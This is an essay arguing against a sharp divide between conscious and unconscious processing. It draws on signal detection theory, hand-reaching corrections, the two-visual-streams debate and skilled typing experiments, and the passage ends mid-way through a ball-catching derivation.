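# Conscious and Unconscious Processing: The Case Against a Sharp Divide

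## What counts as conscious processing, and what a sharp divide would mean

Psychologists and neuroscientists commonly divide what the brain does into conscious and unconscious processing. Conscious processing is accompanied by experience, as when a person hears a voice, feels a pain or thinks about a plan. Unconscious processing happens without experience, as when the body regulates its temperature or blood sugar. Most theories of consciousness are meant to explain what separates the two, and most experiments on consciousness begin by sorting mental states into one group or the other.

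Ordinary speech is hard to classify as either conscious or unconscious. Suppose someone says, "I left the keys on the kitchen table." They meant to say it, heard themselves say it, and could repeat it. But they could say almost nothing about how they found the word "kitchen" or moved the tongue from one consonant to the next. Velmans's *Is Human Information Processing Conscious?* (1991) quotes an estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 nerve and muscle events in a minute of talk, with the tongue changing shape as often as twelve times a second. The planning is no easier to observe. Velmans points out that a speaker who stops in mid-sentence to look for a word may feel some effort but learns nothing about how the search works. It is as reasonable to call the sentence a conscious act as to say that nearly everything that produced it was unconscious.

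### The contrast method

Researchers still have good reasons to keep the division. In *The inevitable contrast*, Morsella and Poehlman (2013) find a version of it in every branch of psychology and neuroscience. Perception researchers distinguish visible stimuli from subliminal ones. Memory researchers separate the facts and events a person can recall from the skills a person merely performs, and researchers who study movement and language distinguish the deliberate side of an action from the motor programs that drive the muscles.

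The division also gives researchers a way to study consciousness, which they cannot observe directly. Shanahan (2010), in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, recommends that science start by comparing the conscious and unconscious conditions, under circumstances as similar as possible, rather than study consciousness "in itself". Shanahan's example is a woman brushing her teeth. On most mornings she takes the toothpaste from the shelf, shapes her grip to the tube, and afterwards remembers nothing about it. One morning the shelf is empty, and she has to think of the new tube in the medicine cabinet. She can mention that thought to her partner, feel annoyed about it and recall it later. In both cases she believed that there was toothpaste, but the belief affected her experience only when the shelf was empty.

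In a typical laboratory use of the contrast method, the experimenter flashes a word or picture so briefly that people notice it on some trials and miss it on others. Participants report after each trial whether they saw it, and the experimenter compares brain activity or behaviour on the "seen" and "unseen" trials. Because the stimulus was identical throughout, any difference is a candidate for what consciousness adds. The neuroscientist Dehaene, who developed the strategy with Lionel Naccache, says the aim is to find out whether some regular form of information processing, and some reproducible kind of neural activity, marks the conscious cases. Global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when it reaches many specialised systems across the brain, draws much of its support from comparisons of this kind.

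The method depends on the assumptions that the trials fall into two groups and that participants can sort them. Both need a closer look, starting with what "conscious" means.

### Being awake, having an experience, having access

People call both whole creatures and single mental states "conscious". Dienes and Seth, in *Consciousness*, illustrate the difference with a man called Tom. If a cinema screen flashes an image that Tom does not know he saw, he is awake and conscious, but he perceives the image unconsciously. If he is dreaming, he has conscious experiences while asleep. Wakefulness comes in degrees, as in drowsiness and sedation, but this doesn't settle whether a single perception can be half conscious.

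The term "conscious state" is ambiguous. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, meaning there is something it is like to be in the state. Access is the availability of a content for report, reasoning and the control of action. The two usually occur together, and a lack of access is easier to establish than a lack of experience. Dienes and Seth describe a five-year-old who uses nouns and verbs correctly, and so in some sense knows which words are which. But she cannot hop on her left leg for a noun and her right for a verb when asked, because her knowledge is available only for using language.

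Some theorists equate consciousness with access, while others hold that people experience more than they can report. In *Studying unconscious processing* (2025), Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, a group of 32 researchers with differing theoretical commitments, set that dispute aside and adopted a working definition. A person processes content consciously if they could report having perceived it when asked, and unconsciously if they cannot report it but it still has a measurable effect on them. By this definition, someone who clearly sees a word but fails to notice that it influenced a later choice has not processed the word unconsciously.

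In *When Perception Becomes Conscious*, Velmans adopts an older, stricter pair of checklists from Bernard Baars and Katharine McGovern. An event counts as conscious if, under the best conditions for reporting, people say they were conscious of it and can report and act on it with accuracy that others can check. It counts as unconscious if there is independent evidence that it occurred, but even under those conditions people neither say they were conscious of it nor manage to report it, use it or avoid it at will. Some cases satisfy neither list, arguably including that of a person who denies having seen a word but picks it out when the experimenter insists on a choice.

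### Three senses of "conscious process"

Velmans separates three things that people might mean by calling a process such as reading, speaking or planning conscious. They may mean that a person is conscious of the process, that the process brings consciousness of its results, or that consciousness affects how the process goes.

Whether silent reading counts as conscious processing depends on what the term means. Velmans gives the example of a remark about dustmen's wages that ends "they will refuse to take the refuse". In the inner voice, the stress falls on the second syllable of the first "refuse" and on the first syllable of the second. To stress each word correctly, the reader must already have worked out the grammar and meaning of the phrase. Nobody notices doing this, so the reader is not conscious of the process, only of its results, which are the words with the right stress and sense.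 Velmans argues that consciousness had no effect here, because the analysis was over by the time the inner sound arrived.

When people work out 17 times 6 in their heads, by contrast, most are aware of some of the steps, perhaps sixty, then forty-two, then the sum. Velmans grants that problem solving and planning are conscious in this way, to the extent that people can introspect on them. Introspection is limited, though, since few people could say how "six sevens" produced "forty-two".

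Whether consciousness has any effect is the most disputed of the three questions. Velmans uses timing to argue that it has none. In one experiment, listeners needed to hear an average of 333 milliseconds of a spoken word to identify it in isolation, but only 199 milliseconds when it came in a normal context. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet had concluded from electrical stimulation of the cortex that a stimulus takes at least 200 milliseconds to become conscious. If so, listeners identify words in context before they are conscious of them. But 199 and 200 milliseconds are nearly the same, and other researchers have challenged Libet's interpretation, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own.

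The argument also leaves a gap, because consciousness of the start of a sentence might still help us process the end, even if we become conscious of each word only after identifying it. Velmans replies that attention provides this help and that consciousness only accompanies attention. Baars, by contrast, holds that consciousness relates input to its context and so removes ambiguity. In 1991 Velmans denied that consciousness enters into any human information processing, but the later paper calls the matter open to question.

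These senses are easy to confuse. "Reading is a conscious process" is true if it means that readers are conscious of what they read, but it does not follow that consciousness carries out the processing that reading requires.

The word "unconscious" also has several meanings. Greenwald's *New Look 3* identifies two in psychological research, outside attention and beyond a person's ability to report validly. Drivers often cannot remember making practised movements, which some writers call unconscious and others call merely habitual or automatic. Psych Web's *Unconscious Thought Processes* gives a longer list, which the psychologists James Uleman and John Bargh compiled in 1989. They found that researchers had called a mental process unconscious because people were unaware of it, it took no effort, nobody intended it, it ran by itself or it resisted control.

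These features do not always occur together. In the Stroop task, people have to name the ink colour of a printed colour word. If the word "red" appears in orange ink, they slow down because they read the word without intending to and cannot help it. Velmans notes that this reading still draws on limited mental resources, so it takes some effort, and the person is well aware of the word. "Automatic" is the better term for such a process, provided it means only that the process runs with little attention, effort or intention. Shanahan instead calls behaviour automatic to the extent that the person is not conscious of the activity that makes it up. This links automaticity to a lack of consciousness by definition, but experiments on skilled action should test whether the two go together.

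### What a "yes, I saw it" depends on

The contrast method relies on reports, and a report depends on both how well the person can tell a stimulus from its absence and how much evidence they want before they say "yes". Signal detection theory is the standard way to measure the two separately, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give the formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

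In an experiment where half the trials contain a faint flash and half contain nothing, the theory assumes that each trial produces some amount of internal evidence for a flash. Because the nervous system is noisy, this amount varies from trial to trial, and an empty trial sometimes yields more evidence than a trial with a flash. Over many trials, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, with the flash curve centered on a higher amount of evidence. In the simplest version of the theory, the curves have equal width. The person's sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence at which the person starts saying "yes", measured from the midpoint between the peaks, so a positive c means the person is cautious about saying "yes".

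An experimenter can work out both from two rates. The hit rate is the share of flashes to which the person says "yes", and the false alarm rate is the share of empty trials to which they say "yes". The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.69) is about 0.5. Then:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

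Now compare two observers who are equally good at the task, each with a d' of 1.

| Observer | Criterion c | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cautious | 1 | 31% | 7% | −0.5 | −1.5 |

In both rows, z(hits) minus z(false alarms) is 1, yet the neutral observer reports seeing more than twice as many of the flashes. On about 38% of flashes, the evidence falls between the two criteria, so the neutral observer reports seeing the flash and the cautious observer, with equally strong evidence, does not. An experimenter who took the reports at face value would conclude that the cautious observer was unconscious of 69% of the flashes and the neutral observer of only 31%.

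Signal detection theory alone does not show which of the two people's reports matches their experience. Both may have had a faint impression that one of them thought too slight to mention. Or experience may begin at a certain level of evidence, and that level may differ between them. The smooth variation of the evidence also does not prove that experience varies smoothly, since a sharp boundary could lie anywhere along the scale.

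The same uncertainty affects the two thresholds researchers have used to draw the line. The objective threshold is the level of stimulation at which a person's judgements fall to chance (d' = 0). The subjective threshold, which is usually higher, is the level at which people stop claiming to see anything. In the 1880s Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow found that people with no confidence about which of two weights was heavier still guessed right more often than chance. Greenwald judged it well established that words presented between the two thresholds can convey some of their meaning.

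Some critics of unconscious perception place the boundary of consciousness at the objective threshold, so that anything a person can discriminate counts as conscious. Velmans objects that this rules out unconscious identification by definition, because the evidence for such identification is correct discrimination without reported awareness. The subjective threshold is closer to what people ordinarily mean by seeing, but Greenwald notes that a person can partly control where it lies, just as they can move a criterion. If the subjective threshold were the boundary of consciousness, instructions to be more careful would shift that boundary.

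### Five ways of denying a sharp divide

On the sharp-divide view, every mental process or state is either conscious or not at any given moment, and there is a real difference between the two groups. Its supporters can accept that reports are fallible and thresholds are crude. The opposing view, that the divide is not sharp, covers at least five different claims.

- Consciousness is graded, so that a state can be more or less conscious as a light can be more or less bright.
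- Consciousness is sometimes indeterminate, so that for some states there is no definite fact about whether they are conscious.
- The criteria for consciousness, such as report, confidence, discrimination and flexible use, come apart, and a state may pass some and fail others.
- Only the results of processing are ever conscious, and the processes themselves never are.
- People attribute consciousness to a state when someone asks about it, and before the question nothing had settled the matter.

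A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others, and some of them conflict. Consciousness could be graded without being indeterminate anywhere, just as a light on a dimmer switch has a definite brightness at every setting. The claim that only results are conscious is compatible with a sharp line that puts every process on the unconscious side. Criteria for consciousness can disagree even if there is a single fact about what is conscious, because some of them may be inaccurate. But if there is no answer until someone asks the question, there was no earlier fact for the criteria to miss and no earlier degree of consciousness to measure.

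The criteria do conflict in practice, and much of the conflict comes from theory. Dienes and Seth consider people who choose the word that has just flashed on a screen more often than chance would predict, but insist they are only guessing. Their seeing is unconscious on a higher-order theory, which requires a person to represent themselves as seeing. It may well be conscious on a re-entry theory, which requires only that activity loop back from later to earlier sensory areas. *Unconscious processes*, an overview, describes a similar split over an entire literature. In 1986, Daniel Holender saw little or no evidence of unconscious perception in findings that other reviewers considered overwhelming evidence for it.

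The philosopher Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, expects such disagreement to persist even if every laboratory adopts the recommendations of Stockart and colleagues, because the parties differ over theoretical foundations. Disagreement would last whether there is a sharp boundary that is hard to locate or no boundary at all, so it cannot by itself show which is the case.

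## Correcting a hand movement without noticing

People adjust almost every reach while the hand is moving, but can rarely describe the adjustments afterwards. Reaching is a useful test of the sharp-divide view because an experimenter can record the correction precisely and separately ask the person about it.

### A tilted line and a jumping target

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked 13 people to draw lines straight ahead of them with a stylus on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed a line from a computer screen in its place. On normal trials the line matched the path of the hand. On other trials the computer tilted it to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, so people had to steer the hand the opposite way to make the line look straight, which they consistently did. Some later papers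 give a larger maximum tilt, such as the 15 degrees in *How do we know what we are doing?* (Sarrazin, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2007), but the original paper lists nothing above 10.

After each trial the experimenters asked which way the hand had moved. People grossly underestimated how far it had strayed from straight ahead. When the researchers later grouped the participants by their answers, nine had misjudged even the direction and four had it right. In a second session people answered by drawing the direction with their eyes closed, and the drawings were also inaccurate. This makes it unlikely that they had felt the angle accurately but couldn't put it into words. Still, underestimating a deviation is different from being unaware of it, and four people did get the direction right.

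Larger deviations are easier to notice. Serrien and Spapé (2011, *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*) rotated the visual feedback in a tracking task by 20 or 60 degrees. People could not tell the 20-degree condition from no rotation, although their paths showed more error and more changes of direction. They did notice the 60-degree rotation. When the experimenters removed the distortion halfway through a movement, only the 60-degree rotation had an after-effect. Size alone might explain that difference, without any role for awareness, because the noticed rotation was three times as large.

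In other experiments, the target moves instead. *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* (Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues, 2013) describes the method Goodale, Pélisson and Prablanc used in 1986. A person looks and points at a light that appears off to one side, and the light shifts slightly while the eyes are still jumping towards it, when vision is partly suppressed. The person cannot see the hand once it starts to move. No participant could report the shift, yet the hand's landing point shifted by as much as the light had. The corrected movements took about as long as ordinary ones and were just as smooth, with no sign of a second movement at the end.

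In *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991) tested people's responses to a displacement they could see. An object moved just as participants began reaching to grasp it, and they had to correct the reach and call out "Tah!" when they became aware of the change. The hand's acceleration peaked 107 milliseconds into these movements, compared with 120 in ordinary ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the correction had begun. The call came 420 milliseconds after the object moved, more than 300 milliseconds after the correction started. The hand corrected just as quickly when people stayed silent, and the call came just as late when they kept the hand still, so neither response slowed the other.

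Castiello and colleagues said they assumed that the call marks the moment of awareness. The call probably comes somewhat later, because a person who has noticed something still needs time to produce a syllable. The gap between correcting and noticing is therefore likely to be shorter than 300 milliseconds, though the experiment cannot show by how much.

### How the motor system corrects a reach

Fast corrections are possible because the motor system does not have to wait for news from the arm. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, set out a widely used model, often called the comparator model. For someone picking up a cup, it works like this:

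1. The person has a goal, to lift the cup, and the motor system represents the desired state, such as a hand closed around the handle.
2. A controller, or inverse model, works out the motor commands that should produce that state, given the cup's position and shape.
3. The commands go to the muscles, and a copy of them, the efference copy, goes to a predictor, or forward model.
4. From the copy, the predictor estimates where the arm will be and what the movement will look and feel like.
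5. A comparison of the predicted state with the desired state allows small corrections to the commands before any feedback arrives.
6. Once feedback does arrive, a second comparison sets it against the predicted sensations, and a mismatch can lead to further correction.

In the tilted-line experiment, the motor commands for a straight stroke lead to a prediction of a straight line. When the line on the screen veers off, the commands change until it is back on course.

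Blakemore and colleagues speculate that people are clearly aware of the goal and the desired state, but not of the commands or the fine adjustments to them. They suggest that people may also be aware of the predicted state, because people feel a movement begin about 80 milliseconds before it does, when there is no feedback yet. In their account, people have only limited awareness of the actual feedback, and are normally unaware of the result of the comparisons as long as the movement succeeds. People can become aware of that result when the mismatch is large, but in 2002 nobody knew how large it had to be.

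One of the experiments they describe only partly fits this list. People moved a robotic arm with the left hand, and a second arm with a foam tip stroked their right palm in response. The experimenters delayed the stroke by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. No one noticed the delays, but the longer the delay, the more ticklish the touch felt. Participants could therefore report a sensation that depended on the mismatch between prediction and feedback, even though they could not report the mismatch itself.

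People's reports of their own movements also depend on what they expected to do. Sarrazin and colleagues had seven people point at a target that jumped sideways on half the trials. Before each movement, participants rated how strongly they expected a jump, and afterwards they retraced the path their hand had taken. When they had strongly expected the jump, they tended to exaggerate the correction in the retracing. When they had to wait six seconds, either before moving or before retracing, they tended to understate the correction. Sarrazin and colleagues concluded that awareness of action combines what people intend with what the motor system does. With seven participants, the result needs support from other studies, but it fits the tilted-line experiment, where people meant to draw a straight line and mostly believed they had.

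On the standard reading of these findings, people are conscious of the goal and of whether they reached it, while the correction happens unconsciously. This is close to Velmans's claim that people are conscious of the results of processing but not of the processing itself. Supporters of a sharp divide can easily accept this reading, since it puts the goal on one side of the divide and the correction on the other.

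### Confidence in deviations people denied

The standard reading relies on people simply denying a deviation they corrected. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) asked whether people who deny a deviation still have some grasp of it. Thirty-one participants lay in an MRI scanner and used a joystick to steer a cursor to a target, which took about two seconds. On 79% of trials the computer rotated the cursor's path. It kept adjusting the angle, which averaged about 20 degrees, so that participants would detect most but not all of the deviations. After each movement, participants said whether there had been a deviation and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5.

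Participants brought the cursor to the target whether or not they reported the deviation. They detected 67% of the deviations and reported one on 17% of the trials that had none. The mean d' was 1.60 and the mean criterion was 0.33, so participants were somewhat cautious about saying "yes".

The important measure was metacognitive efficiency, which shows how well people's confidence tracks whether they are right. Confidence ratings usually track accuracy better when the task is easier, so the researchers had to account for task difficulty. They estimated meta-d', the value of d' that would produce the observed confidence ratings if those ratings drew on all the evidence behind the person's answers, and divided it by d' to get the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the yes-or-no judgement, and a lower value means that some of that evidence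 is lost before the rating.

The M-ratio was 0.99 for "yes" answers and 0.96 for "no" answers. A good score on the "no" answers requires people to be less confident when they have missed a deviation than when there was none. Their average confidence was 3.69 in the first case and 4.63 in the second. Their confidence in a "no" also fell as the cursor's maximum distance from the midline increased. The journal version, *Preserved Metacognition for Undetected Visuomotor Deviations* (2023), also reports equal metacognitive efficiency for the deviations people noticed and those they did not.

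The participants must have used more than the cursor. Pereira and colleagues calculated that a person relying only on the cursor's largest error would have detected 42% of the deviations, but the participants detected 67%. The researchers suggest that people also compared what they saw with a prediction based on their own motor commands, a comparison that, according to the model, happens outside awareness.

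How far this undermines the standard reading depends on what participants meant by "no". They were cautious, and some may have had a faint sense that something was off, too weak to justify a "yes" but enough to lower their confidence. Their "no" answers would then include movements they were partly aware of. Pereira and colleagues lean toward this view when they write that people "still have a 'feel' for their performance". But a confidence rating is also a report, and a low one need not reflect an experience, because something the person did not feel, such as a slight hesitation of the hand, could also make them less sure.

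The studies also asked different questions. Fourneret and Jeannerod asked people where their hand had gone, whereas Pereira and colleagues asked whether anything had been deviated, and used angles about twice as large as the biggest in the earlier study. Pereira and colleagues speculate that people can monitor the size of a mismatch without knowing the position of the hand. If so, both results could be right, and whether people were "aware of the correction" would depend on what the experimenter asked about it. Pereira and colleagues' finding may not carry over from hand movements to seeing, because in several studies of faint visual stimuli, confidence has been a poorer guide after "no" than after "yes".

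Later experiments looked at separate parts of a reach. In *Measuring motor awareness and metacognition of limb position*, 50 people reached for targets and then had to tell the path they had taken from an altered version. They did worse than the researchers had expected, and worst when the start of the path was altered, perhaps because planning the movement left little attention for the limb. Their confidence still rose with their accuracy. Oancea and Tremblay (2026), in *Dissociation between endpoint judgement accuracy and metacognitive ability*, gave 22 people a 20-millisecond glimpse at one of five moments in the first half of a reach, then asked whether they had stopped short of the target or gone past it. Confidence was again higher for correct answers, but it did not become a steadily better guide to accuracy as the glimpse came later.

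People may also fail to use information they have about a movement. In *Feeling lucky?* (2023), all the participants could, when asked, use the felt position of their arm to judge where an unseen reach had ended. Only about a third used this information when rating their confidence in a reach, and it had no detectable effect on the others' ratings.

### One pathway for seeing and another for acting

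Many researchers use anatomy to explain how people can correct a hand movement without noticing. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale proposed that visual information leaves the primary visual cortex along two routes. The ventral stream, which runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe, supports recognition and conscious report. The dorsal stream, which runs to the parietal lobe at the top and back of the head, guides movements as they happen. If this is right, the hand can follow a target accurately using information that never reaches conscious vision.

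The best-known evidence comes from a patient called DF. *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* (2024) reports that carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged the lateral occipital area, part of the ventral stream, on both sides of DF's brain, along with a small area on the right where the parietal and occipital lobes meet. DF could not recognise shapes, objects or faces. DF could post a card through slots set at different angles without error, but could not match the card to the same angles from a distance. By contrast, people with optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the parietal lobe, can describe what they see but have great difficulty reaching for it.

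Schenk's tests of DF, which *Sharing the World* (2025) summarises, suggest that the damage may have spared hand-centred vision rather than vision for action. DF did well on both perceptual and movement tasks when the information concerned the hand, such as which dot was nearer to a finger, but badly on both when it concerned the relation between objects, such as which dot was nearer to a cross. The model also depends heavily on a few patients, especially DF. *Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams* (2025) notes this and adds that the model's originators later proposed that the streams interact in skilled action.

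Evidence in healthy people came mainly from illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks larger inside a ring of small circles than inside a ring of large ones. In 1995 Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale asked people to compare two such discs and then pick one up, and measured how wide they opened their thumb and finger as they reached. The illusion changed people's judgements but seemed to have little or no effect on their grip.

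The difference has shrunk under closer study. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, reviewed six experiments that used the original display. The rings changed the grip by 0.95 to 1.6 millimetres, with the largest figure coming from the 1995 study. The perceptual measurements were less stable. Asking people to compare two ringed discs directly, as the 1995 study did, overestimates the relevant part of the illusion by about half. Asking them to show the size between finger and thumb also exaggerates it, because people widen their fingers by about 1.6 millimetres for each millimetre of actual increase in size.

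Defenders of the two-pathway hypothesis replied that the circles affect grip only because the fingers avoid them as obstacles. Kopiske and colleagues tested this with 144 people in four laboratories, and had reviewers approve the methods before they collected data. Avoiding obstacles should depend on the gap left for the fingers, while the illusion should depend mainly on the size of the surrounding circles, so they varied the circles' size and distance separately. The illusion affected grasping, and obstacle avoidance could not explain the effect.

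Earlier evidence that grasping breaks Weber's law has also weakened. The law holds that the smallest difference in size a person can detect grows with the size of the object. *Grasping follows Weber's law* (2022) found that grasping does follow the law when the measurement reflects how well the grip distinguishes one size from another.

Other researchers still find that illusions affect judgement and grasping differently. In *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2022) found this difference and reported that where people looked did not explain it. Tassone, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced sensitivity to size but preserved perception-action dissociation in older adults*, report that the difference persists in old age. Tassone's thesis of the same year used the Ponzo illusion, in which an object's apparent distance changes how long it looks, and compared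 25 people aged 18 to 25 with 25 aged 60 to 95.

Henke (2024), in *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams*, argues that the wider literature is stronger than the Ebbinghaus dispute suggests. In one experiment, people looked at a hollow face mask, which looks as if it bulges outwards, with a small magnet on its surface. They drew the magnet where it seemed to be, but when they quickly flicked it off, their hands went to where it really was. In another, people saw an object inside an off-centre frame, which makes the object seem shifted, and learned only after the display had gone whether to point to the object's location or report it with a key press. The frame misled the key presses far more than the pointing, and people could not have attended to the display differently for the two tasks.

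Henke concludes that the evidence strongly supports separate visual representations for perception and action, but only moderately supports separate systems that produce them. By this argument, a single repeatable difference between judgement and action, however small, is enough to show that there are two representations. That may be a reasonable standard, but it makes the result less informative about consciousness. A brain could hold two estimates of an object's size or position without the person being conscious of one and wholly unconscious of the other. In the illusion experiments, researchers compare what people judge with what their hands do, but rarely ask them what they feel their hands doing.

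### When people feel the will to move

Benjamin Libet and others studied awareness of starting a movement by asking people to move a finger whenever they liked and to report when they had felt the urge. Across many such studies, people report feeling the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. White (2026), in *Three propositions about conscious experience and their implications for theories of consciousness*, argues that even this feeling is not the start of the action. White uses a control model much like the comparator model, in which a plan generates commands and a copy of the commands goes to an error check. If the copy matches the plan, a brake on the movement is released and the finger moves. On this account, the will to move that people report is the appearance of the copy, a by-product of the system that produces the action. The action starts later, when the brake is released.

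Calling the copy a "by-product" understates its role, because in White's own model the check needs the copy before the movement can go ahead. White can reply that the copy would have the same function if nobody were conscious of it. This follows from a more general view that functions belong to information, not to anyone's consciousness of it. But the case for identifying the felt will with the copy rests on the order of steps in a model and on people's reports of timing, not on a recording of the copy itself.

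The tilted line raises a harder problem for White's account. To keep the line on the screen straight, people sent commands that moved the hand off to one side, so the copy of those commands specified a crooked movement. If people were conscious of the copy, they should have known that their hand was veering. But most believed it had gone nearly straight, which matches what they meant to do better than the commands they sent. White's account could still hold if the copy gives people only the sense that they are about to move, and little or no sense of where the hand will go.

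## Skilled typing and expert action

A reach takes a second or so and has one target. Typing strings together many small reaches, about six a second for a skilled typist, in the order needed to spell a word the typist has chosen. Typists make plenty of errors, and a computer can log each keystroke to the millisecond, so researchers can compare what a typist typed with what the typist says happened.

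### Two loops for one word

The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump explain skilled typing with two linked processes. They call them loops because each one produces something and then checks the outcome. When a typist types "sweat", the account runs like this:

1. An outer loop turns what the typist wants to write into words, and passes on "sweat" as a single unit.
2. An inner loop turns the word into letters and the letters into finger movements, and runs these off in order.
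3. The inner loop checks the movements against feedback from the fingers, much as the comparator model checks a reach.
4. The outer loop checks the word on the screen against the word the typist meant.

This division comes with practice. Novices are thought to rely on working memory, the small store of items a person can keep in mind at once, at every step from planning a word to striking the keys. In experts, according to *Typing expertise in a large student population*, the inner loop handles the keystrokes automatically. Skilled typists also type real words faster than letter strings that are not words. *Non-dominant hand contractions do not facilitate performance under pressure* takes this as a sign that they call up practised sequences rather than assembling each word letter by letter.

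If the outer loop handles only whole words, typists should get worse when they have to think about their hands. Logan and Crump tested this in *The left hand doesn't know what the right hand is doing* (2009). Before each word, a cue told skilled typists to type either the whole word or only the letters that belong to one hand. The hand cue slowed them markedly and led to more errors, even when there was no keystroke to hold back. Picking out the same letters by colour did not disrupt typing in this way. Logan and Crump propose that the outer loop can find out which hand is typing a letter only by monitoring the inner loop's output, which requires slowing the inner loop down.

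Skilled typists also know surprisingly little about the keyboard. In *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) asked typists to fill in the letters on a blank layout. The typists put only 57% in the right place, or about 15 of the 26. When the researchers asked about one key at a time, accuracy rose to 79%, well short of the 94% that typists managed when typing. Vanderbilt University (2013), where the team worked, reported that novices do not appear to learn the key locations in the first place, which suggests that experts did not simply learn the layout and then forget it.

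Typists still have some reportable knowledge of the keyboard. Someone who can place more than half the letters knows a good deal about it, though less than their typing would suggest.

### Errors that the computer added or removed

Logan and Crump's best-known study, published in 2010, put the two loops in conflict by making the screen unreliable. It involved 72 skilled typists in three experiments. In the first, described by Yong (2010) in *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*, 22 people typed 600 words, one at a time, while the computer occasionally altered what appeared. *The fingers don’t lie*, in Science News, reports that the program put common typing errors into about 6% of the words, such as changing "sweat" to "swaet", and secretly corrected about 45% of the typists' actual errors.

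Typists slowed down on the keystroke after a real error, even when the computer had corrected the error before they could see it, but they did not slow down after errors that the computer had inserted. Their explicit judgements instead matched what appeared on the screen. In the second experiment, 24 typists said after each word whether they had typed it correctly. They said they had mistyped about 70% of the words with inserted errors, and that they had correctly typed about 90% of the words whose errors the computer had corrected.

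| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | Usual report | Typing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | "Correct" | Normal |
| Error | Error | "Error" | Slower |
| Error | Correct word | "Correct" | Slower |
| Correct word | Error | "Error" | Normal |

In the third experiment, the researchers told typists in advance what the computer would do and asked them to distinguish real errors and successes from fake ones. The typists now recognised the inserted errors well, but they were as likely to miss a correction by the computer as to notice it.

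In the first experiment, the number of people who reported noticing the trick depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything about the kind of errors they made, the vast majority treated the altered words as their own work. The researchers then asked directly whether the computer might sometimes have shown a correct word after an error, and about 20% still said they had noticed nothing unusual. Some of the other 80% may not have noticed the trick at the time and agreed only because the question revealed it, while others may have had a suspicion too weak to volunteer.

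Logan and Crump infer that two processes detect errors, one using the screen and one using the fingers. The results support this well but are less clear about consciousness, because the researchers asked typists whether the word was right, not whether a keystroke had felt wrong. A typist might feel a slip, see the correct word and reasonably decide that nothing had gone wrong, since screens usually show what people type. In the third experiment, typists who noticed a secret correction must have used something other than the screen, unless they were guessing.

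Typists can detect most of their errors without a screen. When Pinet and Nozari removed the typed text in *Using signal detection theory to investigate the role of visual information*, awareness of errors fell only mildly, while the rate of corrections fell much more. Typists can therefore often report errors using information from their fingers or from the plan that moved them. When the screen shows a correct word, it may override that information rather than supply information the typist lacks. It is also unclear how the two processes are related. Jonathan Cohen, a neuroscientist who commented on the 2010 study for Science News, found it intuitively appealing that the finger-level process should be subordinate to the higher one, but said that nobody yet knew whether it was.

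### Typists who correct an error and deny it

In the two-loop account, a typist corrects an error by sending the whole word through the system again. The outer loop does this, so Logan held that correction needs deliberate, conscious control. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, looked for corrections that typists made without knowing it. Participants heard recorded words of seven or eight letters, had 1.8 seconds to type each one, and then reported whether they had made an error. The instructions stressed that corrected errors still counted.

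In the first of two studies, people pressed the backspace key on 900 of the trials with an error, and on 19% of these they said they had made no error. In the second study, they typed out "yes" or "no", so that a slip of the finger could not produce the wrong answer, and whenever they had pressed backspace the computer also asked whether they had tried to correct the word. They still denied the error on 10% of the trials with a backspace, and on 61% of those trials they also denied trying to correct it. In this study, 82% of the participants denied a correction at least once.

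People may instead have known about the correction and forgotten it within a second or two. Pinet and Nozari reasoned that people remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, so forgotten corrections should cluster in the middle of the word. Instead, denials were slightly more common at the first and last letters. This counts against the most familiar kind of forgetting, though typists working against a deadline might lose track of a correction in some other way. Some denials may also be careless answers, because people reported trying to correct an error on 825 trials without a backspace, though in some of these cases they may have meant to correct it and run out of time. Still, Pinet and Nozari needed to show only that unnoticed corrections sometimes happen, so carelessness would undermine their argument only if it explained all of the denials.

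The automatic part of typing may be able to fix an error by swapping the wrong letter for the next most active one, without going back to the whole word. Muscle recordings fit the idea that some corrections happen early. In *Detecting and correcting partial errors*, Rochet, Spieser and colleagues describe trials in which a person gives the right response, but the muscles for the wrong one have already begun to contract. The person has started an error and stopped it before it became a visible movement. Errors therefore come in degrees, but this doesn't show that awareness of errors also comes in degrees.

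### Catching a ball while misdescribing how

Typists may be unable to report their finger movements because the movements are quick and small. Catching a ball depends on where a person is looking, which is much easier to observe.

When a ball flies straight towards someone, the angle of their gaze above the horizontal tells them whether it will reach them. Suppose the ball leaves at eye level, will arrive at eye level after a time T, and meets no air resistance. Let u be its horizontal speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. After a time t,

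height above the eye = g t (T − t) / 2

distance still to travel = u (T − t)

tangent of the gaze angle = height / distance = g t / (2u)

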